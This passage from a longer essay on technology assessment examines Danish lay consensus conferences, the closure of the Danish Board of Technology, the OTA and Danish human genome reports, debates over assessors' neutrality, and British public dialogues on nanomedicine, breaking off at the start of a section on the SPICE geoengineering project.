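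Writing about that conference in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (1998), Lars Klüver of the Danish Board argues that lay people who can make up their minds on their own premises do as fine a job as an ethicist could, and have a political credibility that no single academic can match. His position at the Board gave him an interest in that conclusion. Still, his claim about political credibility is plausible, since a politician can dismiss one philosopher's opinion more easily than the agreed view of 15 voters.

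Sometimes the Board asked the panel directly about a question of purpose. In September 1995 it held a conference in Copenhagen to obtain lay people's views on gene therapy, "including whether the treatment should be allowed in Denmark" (Danish Board of Technology, *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*). The panel therefore did not have to raise the option of refusal itself.

The choice of topic still limited what a panel could consider. A panel on gene therapy could reject gene therapy, but it was poorly equipped to ask whether the same money would do more good in preventive medicine, unless its members thought to invite someone who knew about that. The Board preferred topics of middling size, which ruled out the broadest discussions of what a country wants from its research. It also preferred topics that were about to come before Parliament, which limited panels further because by then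 somebody had usually drafted a law or a budget.

### Animals in the biotechnology programme

The strongest claim for the conferences' influence concerns research funding. In November 1986 the education minister, Bertel Haarder, proposed a national biotechnology programme worth 500 million kroner over four years. Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1986) lists aims including stronger exports, cheaper medicines, more nutritious food and a cleaner environment. Livestock was one of eight research areas, and the plan did not exclude genetically modifying animals.

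When Folketinget (1986) first debated the plan on 4 December, no speaker raised the subject. Members talked about surplus crops, pollution-free industry and the decline of biology in schools. But in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), dated 7 May, the research committee insisted that the programme could not support genetic manipulation of humans or higher animals. Researchers working on higher animals could receive money only for experiments on cells. Parliament adopted the amended programme on 21 May by 103 votes to 6.

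This was an identifiable decision about development priorities. Companies could still spend their own money on such animals, but public research funds could no longer go to developing them. The Board held its first lay conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, in the same year. Later writers connected the two events. Sclove writes that conferences in the late 1980s influenced Parliament to exclude the animals. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology*, part of a course on public dialogue, goes further, crediting the conferences with "unequivocal effects on policy making" and giving genetic modification as an example of Parliament writing a panel's recommendations into legislation.

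The parliamentary record supports a much weaker claim, partly because the date of the conference is unclear. According to Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987), the record of the final debate, Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the small Left Socialist party told the chamber on 21 May that the Board had "just" held its conference. She did not give the date, and the committee's report does not mention the event. The committee had written the exclusion by 7 May. Its members may have heard the panel's conclusions in time if the panel met a few weeks earlier, but not if it met after that date.

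Bruun Olesen was also the only speaker to mention the conference. She used it to argue against the whole programme, and her party voted no. She said the participants disagreed about gene technology but shared doubts, because they had encountered too many unanswered questions and too much confusion among the scientists and industry representatives. She did not say that they had recommended anything about animals.

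The members who defended the exclusion gave other reasons. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, said it had come about partly because Parliament had had time for discussion. She recalled countless meetings around the country where the thought of fantastical animals had terrified audiences. Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party, who chaired the committee, said people no longer needed to fear that the programme would be used to create such animals. Both were responding to public anxiety, but Hilden had encountered it at ordinary meetings.

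Danish politicians were already cautious about gene splicing. In April 1986, when parliament debated new legislation on it (Folketinget 1986), a Christian People's Party speaker welcomed the bill's strict limits and said it stemmed from an earlier resolution that had passed with a very broad majority. He added that researchers and industry had asked for guidelines in good time. The law that followed banned the release of genetically engineered organisms unless the environment minister approved it in special cases. According to The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release*, no other country had put such rules in an Act of Parliament.

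Animals came onto the agenda between December and May, and the Board's work on gene technology may have helped put them there. But the panel was probably one expression of a wider public unease that members of Parliament were hearing about anyway. On this evidence, it is hard to say whether the programme would have included animals without the conference.

Research on the conferences in general supports the same conclusion. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), Simon Joss surveyed and interviewed Danish members of Parliament and concluded that participation helps decision makers with their own assessment of a technology but does not replace it. The members generally appreciated the conferences, and Sclove reports that several eagerly took the reports down from their office shelves to show him. But members can value a report without changing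 their votes because of it. Nearly ten years later, Blok (2007) still found in *Experts on public trial* that few people had studied empirically how far such conferences made expertise more democratic, despite the academic attention they had received.

### What the programme was for

The 1987 debate also included a broader argument about purposes, largely without the lay panel. In March the environmental group NOAH wrote to the committee that biotechnology needed clear goals, above all the greatest possible harmony with the ecological system. NOAH wanted public money kept for research that companies would not pay for, such as vaccines for poor countries and methods for organic farming. It argued that medicines for the diseases of rich countries would attract private money anyway. Haarder replied that the letter was conceptually unclear and no basis for discussing an advanced research programme.

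Yet he then tabled amendments that were somewhat closer to NOAH's position. The accompanying notes stated that the programme should include socially important research with no short-term commercial use, and mentioned ecology, the consequences for developing countries and the replacement of crude oil with plant material. NOAH may not deserve much credit for this, since Rahbæk Møller had asked for some of the same things in December.

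Bruun Olesen was unimpressed because the programme reserved no money for any of these subjects. Rahbæk Møller agreed that this was a fault, but said his side could not have got such a provision through a Parliament with a centre-right majority. Bruun Olesen objected mainly to the timing. She wanted the public to debate what biotechnology was and what people wished to use it for before the state began awarding grants.

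The timetable supports her claim. Haarder had invited research proposals with a deadline of about 1 December 1986, three days before the first parliamentary debate. Rahbæk Møller called this a blunder. Haarder thought it was an advantage because it had saved months, and he promised that applicants for the newly added purposes would compete on equal terms. By the time the lay panel met, scientists had written their applications around the government's original aims.

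The engineers' society for technology assessment instead told the committee that assessment had to be far more binding on the big decisions than under an earlier state technology programme. The committee did not go that far, and Parliament did not promise to follow the Board's advice, but the amendments strengthened the Board and gave it more to do. Haarder's original plan would have split the work of informing the public and assessing the technology among several bodies. The amended version put the Board in charge of the money, with 3 million kroner for the rest of 1987 and 6 million for 1988.

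### Screening, irradiation and Novo Nordisk

Sclove lists three other decisions that he connects with the conferences, and the evidence for them is thinner.

He writes that the conferences of the late 1980s influenced Parliament to limit the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance. The Board did hold a conference on the human genome in 1989, so the subject fits. But in his summary he does not identify the law or describe how the panel's views reached the people who drafted it. Without knowing which law he means, nobody can apply the third test.

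Food irradiation is a somewhat better case. A panel considered it in 1989, and Parliament afterwards decided against irradiating any food except dry spices. Sclove describes a prohibition, but the Open University's course describes advice against government funding. The unusual exception for spices would be good evidence of the panel's influence if the panel proposed it, but neither account attributes it to the panel.

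The claim about Novo Nordisk, the Danish biotechnology company, would matter most if true, because it concerns a company's research. According to Sclove, Novo Nordisk re-evaluated its research and development strategies in the early 1990s after the panel's report condemned animals designed for industrial farming and endorsed work on incurable diseases. His account shows at most that the review came after the report. He does not say what the company stopped or started, and Novo Nordisk already made insulin, so it had good commercial reasons to prefer medicine to redesigned livestock.

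He also quotes an unnamed European industrialist who said that participatory assessment had helped product developers foresee "some of the negative reactions" and improve their products early. This benefits a company, but the company can keep the same goal and find a version of the product that people will tolerate.

The effect on public opinion is better documented, though the cause is again uncertain. A European Commission study in 1991 found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their country's biotechnology policies. The Board subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and by 1995 about 35 per cent of Danes knew of the consensus conferences. But Denmark also had a strong tradition of adult education. Haarder reminded Parliament in 1986 that evening classes and folk high schools were already running courses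 on the subject, and that the programme's budget for public information was tiny by comparison.

### The closure

All of these examples date from the Board's first seven or eight years. When Sclove argued for the method in 2010, he could point to its spread to at least 16 other countries, but his examples of decisions in Denmark were about twenty years old. The following year, the Danish parties agreed to stop funding the Board.

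On 15 November 2011 all the parties in Parliament agreed how to distribute the research reserve, a pool of state money for research. They raised the reserve for 2012 by 300 million kroner, to 986 million, and financed the increase partly by ending the Board's grant. The grant was 10.5 million kroner in 2011, equal to only 3.5 per cent of the increase. The Socialist People's Party was part of the government that closed the Board, although its spokesman had demanded in 1986 that the Board run the assessment work.

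Morten Østergaard, the minister for research, introduced the repeal bill on 1 February 2012. The bill's notes contain no criticism of the Board's work. They present the closure as a consequence of the budget agreement and add that the government wished to "free up" the field that the Board had covered. Østergaard (2012) repeated this second reason in his statement to Parliament, *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, but neither text explains the phrase. Presumably ministers thought that universities, consultants and others could do such work if somebody wanted it, which resembles the argument that OTA duplicated other agencies.

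The Board still existed at the end of 2011, although Participedia gives that year for its dissolution. The parties made their agreement in 2011, but the 1995 Act remained in force until the following June. The queen signed the repeal, Lovtidende's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), on 18 June 2012. It was published in the official gazette on 19 June and took effect on 20 June.

On 18 November 2011, three days after the agreement, eleven directors and officials of similar bodies elsewhere in Europe wrote to the speaker of the Danish Parliament. They belonged to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), and Armin Grunwald, who ran the German Parliament's assessment office, signed first. They called the Board an "innovative frontrunner in public participation" and urged Parliament to reconsider (EPTA, 2011). Ulla Burchardt, who chaired the responsible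 committee of the German Parliament, sent her own letter the same day. Much of that letter, *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology* (Burchardt, 2011), repeats the network's word for word, so the two should not count as independent opinions.

The letters show how the Board's reputation had shifted. The signatories mentioned an international award, a European Commission contract and World Wide Views on Global Warming, a 2009 exercise in which about 4,000 citizens in 38 countries deliberated on the same day. They did not name any Danish law or budget that the Board had influenced. It was perhaps natural for foreign colleagues to praise the Board's international work, but Danish politicians looking for savings needed to hear what Denmark would lose.

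The Danish country report in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* (2012), which gives the Board's side, attributes the Board's weak position to ten years of "block politics". It says this strong divide between left and right reduced dialogue and joint action in Parliament, and with them the demand for independent assessments. Requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen remarkably over the previous five years. The report also maintains that Danish members of Parliament generally valued the Board's work highly.

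This explanation is partly convincing. A government that can count on its own majority has less need of a neutral report to win over the opposition. In 1987 Haarder had to amend his programme to get the opposition's agreement, which allowed outside advice to influence it. But in 2011 the polarised parties agreed unanimously on research funding, and their agreement included abolishing the Board. They did so despite the appreciation the Board enjoyed, much as OTA had been closed despite Ron Packard's praise.

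The Board's independence may have added to the problem. Because members of Parliament could not sit on its governing board and did not control its agenda, few of them had a personal stake in its survival. The country report seems to reach a similar conclusion, since it states that the Board's successor would need a closer relationship with individual parliamentary committees in 2013 and 2014.

### The foundation that replaced it

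The repeal bill allowed the ministry to transfer the Board's assets to a public organisation, a commercial foundation or a private company. The Board became a foundation and kept its English name. Without an annual state grant, it depended on projects funded by others. The European Commission was already an important funder, and the Board was leading a €5.4 million Commission project to establish parliamentary technology assessment in more European countries. The sum equalled nearly four years of the old Danish grant, although the work spanned several countries.

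The change affected who could set the questions. Under the 1995 Act, the governing board could use the grant to study a subject that no minister or company wanted discussed. A foundation that depends on project funding can still propose subjects and turn down work, but it has to find someone willing to pay for each study. Funders often set the aim in their call for proposals, before any citizens are recruited. An agency that wants advice on how to introduce a technology responsibly has little reason to pay for a panel on whether to introduce it at all.

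The foundation's subjects could also move away from Denmark. In the country report, the Board expected international work to become one of its main activities because technology and its regulation were becoming international. This was a reasonable response to the technology, and it also suited an organisation whose largest known project came from Brussels. Lay panels could still write their own questions and reports within each project. But the Danish Parliament no longer had a public body legally required to bring it the citizens' conclusions, which it had once debated a few days or weeks after a panel met.

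## Whether an assessment body can judge ends: the human genome reports and the dispute over neutrality

OTA and the Danish Board both studied the mapping of the human genome, the complete set of human genes. OTA's analysts published their report in April 1988, and a Danish lay panel finished its own in November 1989. The two reports allow a nearly direct comparison of how experts and citizens handle questions of purpose. The reports' differences also bear on an older dispute about whether assessors can, or should, stay neutral about the ends a technology serves.

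### Two reports on the human genome

By the mid-1980s biologists could locate many individual human genes, and some wanted a concerted effort to map all of them. The most ambitious version would also determine the order of the more than 3 billion chemical units in human DNA. Cost estimates ran to billions of dollars, and many scientists feared that the project would take money and talent from small research groups.

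The House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked OTA for a study, and three other committees added points of their own. The foreword to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Mapping Our Genes* (1988) lists four things that Congress wanted to know: how to assess the reasons for genome projects, how to fund them, how to coordinate the agencies involved, and how to balance international scientific cooperation against economic competition. An inquiry into reasons could have included asking what the projects were for. The other three points took the projects for granted, as did OTA's subtitle, *How Big? How Fast?*

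The Danish panel met from 1 to 3 November 1989 at Christiansborg, the parliament building in Copenhagen. Its 32-page final document is TeknologiNaevnet's *Consensus Conference on the Application of Knowledge Gained from Mapping the Human Genome* (1989). TeknologiNaevnet was the Board's Danish name at the time. As the title indicates, the conference was about using the knowledge, and the panel did not have to advise on which agency should be in charge.

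The chapter on ethics was the shortest in OTA's report, at 11 of 218 pages. Sclove found that the 15-page summary, usually the only part that Congress read, included none of its substance. The Danish panel began its report with its social concerns and returned to them on nearly every page. Its members recalled the eugenic programmes of the 1930s and feared that parents might one day seek an abortion because a fetus was colour-blind or left-handed. Fourteen of the 15 members asked for a law that would ban screening fetuses for such conditions in most circumstances.

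The two groups also treated some of the same subjects differently.

| Subject | OTA's analysts, 1988 | Danish lay panel, 1989, as Sclove reports it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as genetically normal | Cultures will always differ, and people will debate it | Early diagnosis may lead people to aspire to perfection, so the public should debate it now |
| Research money | Genome work will compete with fields such as neuroscience and cancer | Basic genetics deserves support, but so does research on the environment's role in disease and on the social consequences of science |
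| Other ways to improve health | Not part of the main comparison | Many proven measures go unused while scientists look for exotic technical fixes |

Sclove is right about OTA's summary, with small exceptions. The summary opens with a quotation from the ecologist Garrett Hardin on the difficulty of comparing one good with another, and it closes with questions Congress might ask the agencies, including whether genome projects reflected "national needs and social priorities". But someone who read only the summary would not learn what the ethical problems were.

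He is less fair to the ethics chapter. He rightly calls its conclusion on genetic normality bland, but on the page before, the analysts wrote that eugenic programmes are "offensive" because they single out particular people and threaten the idea of human dignity. They also discussed whose diseases should come first, which is a question of purpose. Inherited disorders of haemoglobin are common in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and southern Europe, and the countries affected would gain most if scientists considered worldwide prevalence when choosing which parts of the genome to map. The chapter was also about a third as long as the entire Danish document, so its small share of the OTA report partly reflects how much technical material the report contained.

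The chapter is weakest on whether anyone should map the genome at all. The analysts called this question "moot" because the work had been under way for more than a decade and nobody had made a concerted effort to prohibit it. But that history doesn't show that there were good reasons for the work. The analysts said elsewhere that nobody had yet decided whether to sequence the whole genome. They expected pilot projects to settle the matter by showing whether sequencing was efficient and scientifically sensible, which treats the decision as a question of means.

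OTA left the genome programme's aims to others, but its neutrality did not stop it from ranking ways to run the programme. It described an interagency task force as one of the "least problematic" ways to organise the work and a single lead agency as politically troublesome. *Mapping Our Genes. Genome Project*, a contemporary notice in a health assessment journal that Cambridge University Press put online in 2009, reported that OTA thought a task force would be best.

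The committees' requests explain the summary better than a shortage of ethicists does. LeRoy Walters, who directed a bioethics centre at Georgetown University, chaired the advisory panel, and OTA commissioned work from the Oxford philosopher Jonathan Glover. The committees had asked about money and coordination, and the analysts put the answers in the summary, where the committees would find them.

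Neither report is easy to link to a change in the purpose of genome research. The analysts concluded their ethics chapter by saying that the science should be accompanied by some means of addressing ethical issues. According to the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995), the American programme set aside 3 per cent of its research budget to study ethical, legal and social implications. The chapter may have influenced that decision, but many people could have had the same idea, and the money paid for studies of the consequences without altering the programme's aims. Sclove credits the Danish conferences with a restriction on genetic screening in hiring and insurance, not on screening fetuses.

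### Testing people for chemicals

The Danish panel might have dwelt on ethics because its members were Danish, not because they were lay people. To check this, Sclove compared two American reports from 2006 on biomonitoring, the measurement of environmental chemicals in people's bodies. A committee of the National Research Council, which carries out expert studies for the National Academies, wrote one. A lay panel in Boston wrote the other, using the Danish method.

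The gap was smaller this time, since the experts raised ethical issues throughout their report and in its summary. Sclove suggests they did so because the committee and its reviewers included public health specialists, who are used to such issues. If so, the choice of experts can matter as well as the presence of lay people.

Where the groups differed, the experts often identified an ethical problem and recommended more research on it. Peter Blair, a division director at the National Academy of Sciences, has acknowledged that the Council's procedure is not well suited to reaching agreement on fundamental values. The Boston panel was more willing to propose a rule. It wanted a law to keep test results from employers and insurers unless the person tested agreed in writing.

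The two groups also had somewhat different ideas of what the testing was for. The experts worried about how to report results without unduly alarming the public. The lay panel hoped the results would help people make decisions about their health and encourage companies to develop safer chemicals. When levels of a chemical in people's bodies were rising, the panel wanted officials to try to reduce exposure even if the health effects were uncertain.

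Two pairs of reports are not much evidence. Sclove, an advocate of participation, selected and interpreted both pairs, and he warns that his comparison is partly subjective. The Danish panel and OTA had different tasks. A second panel of 15 Danes might also have taken a different view of fetal screening. The experts supplied far more technical detail and depth, which is why Sclove wants institutions to use both methods.

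Giving values more space also doesn't guarantee judging them well. Someone who thinks parents should decide about screening for themselves may find the Danish panel's near-unanimity worrying. Still, the pairs are good evidence that lay people can form definite views about ends when the subject is technical. In the genome case, the experts had such views too, but most of their readers never saw them.

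### Values that change with the technology

The lawyer Laurence Tribe had worked on the 1969 National Academy of Sciences report that helped inspire OTA. In 1973 he argued that assessment treats values as fixed inputs, much as Emilio Daddario had proposed. This approach fails if the technology changes what people want.

In its genome chapter, for example, OTA asked how a complete map would change people's perceptions of themselves and others. The analysts explained that as scientists traced the pathways from genes to behaviour, people might come to doubt that they really choose their actions, and might then see less justification for blame or guilt. People who thought this way would probably judge later genetic technologies differently from people in 1988. The Danish Board of Technology similarly asked, when it introduced its 1995 conference on gene therapy, how repeated repairs to the body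 would affect people's view of themselves and of disease.

Assessors can still use present values despite Tribe's criticism, since nobody has any others to start from. But the criticism means that one assessment, however good, cannot settle the matter for long. It also means that assessors should describe which values a technology is likely to strengthen or weaken.

Majone (1977), in *Technology Assessment in a Dialectic Key*, made the related argument that laws, markets and public agencies affect which alternatives inventors consider and how well a technology works in practice. A technology's effects therefore depend on institutional choices as much as on laboratory work. He thought, for example, that American nuclear engineers had become so conscious of risk largely because of public pressure. Where the nuclear industry had developed without critics, it had produced few safety features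 such as the containment shells standard in the United States.

Assessors therefore cannot leave public argument until the technical work is done. Majone wanted them to criticise assumptions, arguments and conclusions systematically at every stage, in the tradition of Greek dialectic. One way to do this is through adversarial hearings, in which opposing experts question each other. Such hearings suit what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called trans-scientific questions, which can be stated in technical terms but which science cannot answer. Majone also doubted that peer review was enough, because specialists tend to share assumptions and a large project may employ most of the people who understand it.

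OTA consulted several hundred experts on the genome and still published the claim that whether to proceed was a moot question. A hearing with a determined opponent of mapping would probably have exposed the weakness of that claim. Cross-examination can show that an end rests on a mistaken belief, as when people want a medical procedure that does not work. But when both sides have their facts right and want different things, it can only make the disagreement clearer.

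### Whether ends are open to argument

An assessor who considers ends has to believe that argument can make some progress on them. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann doubted that it could. He saw modern society as separate systems, such as law, science and the economy, each with its own logic and no centre steering them. People no longer share a single morality, and he thought that moral language tends to harden their conflicts. Followers of his theory added that nobody can judge a technology ethically when its consequences are unpredictable.

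In *Technology assessment*, an essay on this quarrel, Armin Grunwald replies that governments steer technology all the time, for instance by funding research and by setting the rules that brought in lead-free petrol and then the catalytic converter. To do this well, they need to understand the present situation, know which means produce which results, and have what Grunwald calls "orienting knowledge", or knowledge about the purposes of steering. Empirical research alone cannot provide this last kind of knowledge, but ethics still needs empirical research to show how to reach a goal.

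Grunwald treats Luhmann's point about disagreement as an argument for ethics. He defines morals as the rules people actually live by, and ethics as reasoning about what to do when those rules conflict. If everyone shared one morality, nobody would need ethics. In response to the point about unpredictable consequences, he says that people can argue about whether to send humans into space without forecasting everything that might follow.

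His answer is less complete on who would act on the advice. He accepts that responsibility for technology is scattered and that this weakens any ethics addressed mainly to individual engineers. In the genome case Congress could act, because its annual appropriations largely determined the pace of the federal projects. But while Congress could decide the purposes of those projects, that would not settle the purposes of private work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, was paying for genetic maps and databases, and at least one company was claiming the right to copyright the maps it made.

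Grunwald does not promise agreement either. He thinks ethical reflection can offer solutions that the opposing sides have missed, but cannot resolve every moral conflict or make anyone adopt the result. This claim is enough to justify an assessment body that discusses ends, but not one that ranks them.

### Two meanings of neutrality

An assessment body that makes no recommendations can also make the much stronger claim that its analysis contains no value judgments. Critics of neutrality often have that claim in mind, while its defenders may only want assessors not to make recommendations.

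Lucivero and colleagues argue that every assessment evaluates something, that evaluation requires a standard of good and bad, and that an assessor who uses one has taken a position. They regard neutrality as a myth that hides these standards. Their argument undermines the claim that an assessment can be free of values, but it does not show that assessors must recommend anything, because a person can apply a standard without endorsing it. OTA's staff did this with the three visions of communication in *Critical Connections*.

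The choice of standards is harder to defend in this way. Somebody has to decide which ends to compare, and readers may never learn which ones were left out. Lucivero and colleagues want practitioners to make such choices visible and to let participants question them. They leave open whether an assessor should then propose one position as better for society, so although they criticize neutrality, they do not claim that an assessment body should choose ends.

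OTA sometimes took care to look neutral. John Gibbons explained that the agency offered an even number of options so that nobody could accuse it of favouring the middle one. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, whom Sclove quotes, concluded that OTA had adopted neutrality as "a political survival strategy" and that its experts had opinions which the agency chose not to reveal. This practice of offering an even number of options may have protected OTA, but it did not help people whose preferred end was missing from all of them.

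The policy analyst Granger Morgan takes a more favourable view. He accepts that value-free analysis does not exist, but compares it to a life without sin, which people have long thought worth striving for even though nobody achieves it. The comparison works well for handling evidence, where analysts should try to keep their wishes out, but less well for choosing subject matter. Analysts who tried to keep values out of a study of fetal screening would have to omit most of what people care about in it.

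Sclove instead proposes analysing a disputed technology openly from several value standpoints. OTA did something like this in a 1994 study of technology and sustainable development. The study considered several conflicting points of view, and its outside advisers included leading critics of conventional economics such as Herman Daly and Donella Meadows. Sclove treats the study as an exception. It was also about developing countries, where OTA may have found it safer to question economic growth than in the United States.

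### Ethics without a verdict

Robert Cook-Deegan, who had directed OTA's genome study, returned to the subject three decades later in an essay with Zach Graves for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. *Incorporating Ethics Into Technology Assessment* (Graves and Cook-Deegan, 2019) proposes that assessments for Congress should explain the values at stake without endorsing a policy. One example is law enforcement agencies' demand that technology companies build a way around the encryption on their phones. Assessors could explain what weaknesses this would create and how it would affect privacy and sales abroad. Elected representatives would then weigh those drawbacks against a possible reduction in terrorism and other crime.

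They expect critics to object that ethical analysis might antagonise members of Congress whose support the office needs, fit badly with empirical methods, or encourage too much caution. They reply to the last objection that ethics can also consider the harm done by delay. For example, about 37,000 people a year were dying on American roads, so a politician who wants to stop tests of self-driving cars after an accident should consider the deaths that such cars might one day prevent.

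This is a sensible plan, but it is less neutral than they suggest. They want assessors to separate "real ethical issues from hyperbolic fears", but an analyst who calls a fear hyperbolic has already made a judgment. In 1989 an expert might well have called the Danish panel's worry about left-handed fetuses hyperbolic. They also hope ethical analysis will help counter federal agencies' excessive aversion to risk, which assumes that the agencies are too cautious.

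One of the four replies in Issues in Science and Technology's *Ethics in Technology Assessment* (2020) came from a professor at Arizona State University, who asked whose ethics should prevail, since trying to harm the fewest people is only one ethical position among several. The professor also doubted that assessment was better suited to such questions than other forms of deliberation, including Congress's own. The question of whose ethics should prevail has no complete answer, because an assessor can present several ethical positions but still has to decide which ones to include. A lay panel reduces the influence of professional ethicists on that decision, but makes it depend more on which 15 people take part.

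The science policy director of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, attributed part of the disagreement to the two ways people have always understood technology assessment. Some see it as expert advice for legislators, which need not include ethics. Others see it as a way to strengthen democratic control over science and technology, and they consider values the reason for doing it.

Sclove, who wrote one of the replies, thought that even ethical analysis could be too narrow, because it tends to consider effects on particular people or groups. An ethical study of the interstate highways might have weighed fast travel against deaths in crashes, but missed that America's demand for petrol would give it a reason to expand its military power in the Middle East. He expects lay participants to notice such effects on the structure of society more often than organised interests do, though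 his example relies heavily on hindsight.

### The claim of elected politicians

The main objection to all of these proposals is that choosing ends is the job of elected politicians. Nobody voted for OTA's analysts or for the 15 members of the Danish panel. Someone who understands DNA sequencing has no special authority on whether parents should be able to select their children's traits, so presenting their opinion on that as expert advice would be misleading. Lay panellists do not have this problem, but they are too few to speak for a country.

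The usual reply is that setting out rival ends is different from choosing one, as *Critical Connections* showed. Even when the Danish panel asked for a law, it was not choosing for the country, because Parliament could ignore the request. Politicians keep their full authority when everyone recognises a recommendation as the opinion of 15 citizens.

In practice, though, assessors can narrow politicians' choices without recommending anything. OTA's analysts took one option off the list when they called it moot whether to map the genome. They also left the substance of the ethics chapter out of the summary, which made it unlikely that most members of Congress would hear about the rival ends. The reply therefore holds only if politicians can see how the assessors compiled the list and can ask for additions.

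The early history of the genome projects also casts doubt on the objection's assumption that elected politicians would make the choice if assessors stayed out of it. The Department of Energy began planning its programme in 1985 and started work in late 1986, after meetings with scientists about what was technically possible. OTA dates the issue's arrival on the public agenda to 1987, and the department spent $4.2 million on its programme that year. By the time OTA reported in April 1988, Congress had voted specific sums for genome work at the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. Officials and scientists had largely settled what the work was for, leaving legislators to decide how much to spend and who should coordinate it.

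Anyone who believes that decisions about ends belong to elected politicians should therefore want assessors to raise questions of purpose with them early, before an agency has a programme to defend. Politicians may not welcome this, as OTA found, and an expert office that depends on them for money has reason to wait until a committee asks. A lay panel that writes its own questions faces less of this pressure, though it needs help with the science.

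The two methods can work together. In 1993 a Dutch consensus conference on animal biotechnology started from an earlier OTA study. The lay panel could rely on the experts for technical background and concentrate on which uses of animals it found acceptable. The Dutch parliament remained free to disagree.

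## Public dialogues tied to research decisions: nanotechnology, geoengineering and asteroids

The influence of the Danish panels is hard to trace partly because they reported to a parliament that was not necessarily about to vote on their subject. When a research funder or a space agency consults lay people shortly before making its own decision, anyone can compare their advice with that decision. British research councils tried this with nanotechnology in 2008 and with a geoengineering experiment in 2011, and NASA tried it with an asteroid mission in 2014. The French state held a much larger debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, but protesters halted much of it.

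### Nanotechnology for healthcare, 2008

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. It became a public issue in Britain in 2003, partly because the Prince of Wales had spoken about it. Bitter arguments over genetically modified crops and mad cow disease had already damaged trust in science. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a public debate "at a stage when it can inform key decisions". In terms of the Collingridge dilemma, the technology was still early enough in its development to change easily.

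In *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, an essay on his blog Soft Machines, the University of Sheffield physicist Richard Jones describes what followed. A citizens' jury in Halifax heard six witnesses over eight evenings in 2005 and discussed a wide range of applications. Four further exercises in 2006 and 2007 each focused on a single application or aspect of nanotechnology. But organisers did not always make clear what they wanted from the public, which left room for suspicion that they were seeking "a gloss of legitimacy" for decisions already made.

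The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's lead funder of nanotechnology, wanted to invite proposals for large projects on nanotechnology in healthcare and had about £15 million to spend, according to Corbyn (2008) in *Special deliveries get smaller*. The money could not cover such a wide field, so the council had to choose one or two areas. An earlier post, Soft Machines' *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology*, shows that it planned to involve the public before choosing.

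A consultancy ran the workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea in spring 2008. A group of 22 lay people met twice in each city, which would make 88 in all. Scientists and social scientists took part. Council staff also attended, which many participants saw as a sign that the council was serious. Researchers, doctors and companies had already helped to list six possible areas, and the participants had to discuss these and say which should come first.

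The participants' preferences followed from their main aim, which was to give people more control over their own health. They put early diagnosis first because it would give people information they could use to change how they lived, and better-targeted drugs for serious diseases second. They had the most misgivings about "theranostics", automatic devices that diagnose a condition and release the treatment. Jones explains in *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (Soft Machines, 2008) that people saw such devices as potentially disempowering.

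Some participants also asked whom the research was for. One man in London thought the government was investing in science for the benefit of industry and wondered, "what about the patient". Most did not object to companies taking part, but they wanted public money to produce public value. They also did not want the council to be too cautious, because they thought the field might stagnate.

In June 2008 the council invited proposals on early diagnosis and targeted drug delivery, the two areas the participants had rated highest. The council had also consulted researchers, doctors and companies before a committee of about a dozen experts from universities and industry made the final recommendation.

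People immediately disagreed about how much the public had influenced the council's funding decisions. Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, reported that the council had declined to fund certain research largely because of public objections. Liam Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, replied that it was not ruling out any area of research. He said the dialogue had contributed to the priorities of one funding call, and scientists could still apply for funding in every area of nanotechnology the council covered. Jones, commenting under Soft Machines' *What the public think about nanomedicine*, called the headline "quite the opposite of the truth", since the participants had strongly supported nanomedicine and the amount of money had not changed.

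Even on Blackwell's account, the public helped decide what some research money was for. The best evidence that they made a difference is Jones's remark to Corbyn that scientists had been "really excited" about theranostics, which suggests that experts deciding alone might well have included it. Jones advised the council and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, so he had an interest in its success but was also well placed to know what the experts wanted. He said he knew of no other public consultation, in Britain or elsewhere, that had tangibly determined funding. Denmark's exclusion of animals from its biotechnology programme in 1987 would be an earlier case if the lay panel there had any part in it.

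*Public Dialogue Review* (Doubleday and Teubner, 2012), a study of 14 exercises by British research councils, adds that council staff found the participants' reasons more valuable than their ranking. This makes sense because the ranking covers only the six listed areas, and a reason such as wanting more control can also guide decisions about research that nobody has yet proposed. The council promised to tell applicants and reviewers about the participants' hopes and concerns. Jack Stilgoe, then at the think tank Demos, said the real test would be how different the projects looked. Four years later, Doubleday and Teubner recorded effects on the council and on the call but not on individual projects, though they warned that such effects can be slow to appear.

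The participants could rank purposes within nanomedicine, but the money was reserved for nanotechnology. Doubleday and Teubner see this limit in all the councils' dialogues, where people mostly end up discussing research-intensive and often high-tech answers to social problems, no matter how careful the facilitators are. A man in Sheffield, for example, said that "a lot of money should be put into prevention". The council could respond by funding devices that detect disease early, but not by paying for exercise classes or cleaner air.

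### SPICE and its review, 2010 to 2012

Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was a publicly funded British research project that began in 2010. Its scientists studied solar radiation management, a kind of geoengineering, to learn whether particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. Part of the project looked at delivering the particles through a 20-kilometre pipe held in place by a giant helium balloon. The researchers wanted to test a smaller version outdoors by pumping a few dozen litres of water up a one-kilometre hose, mainly to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind.

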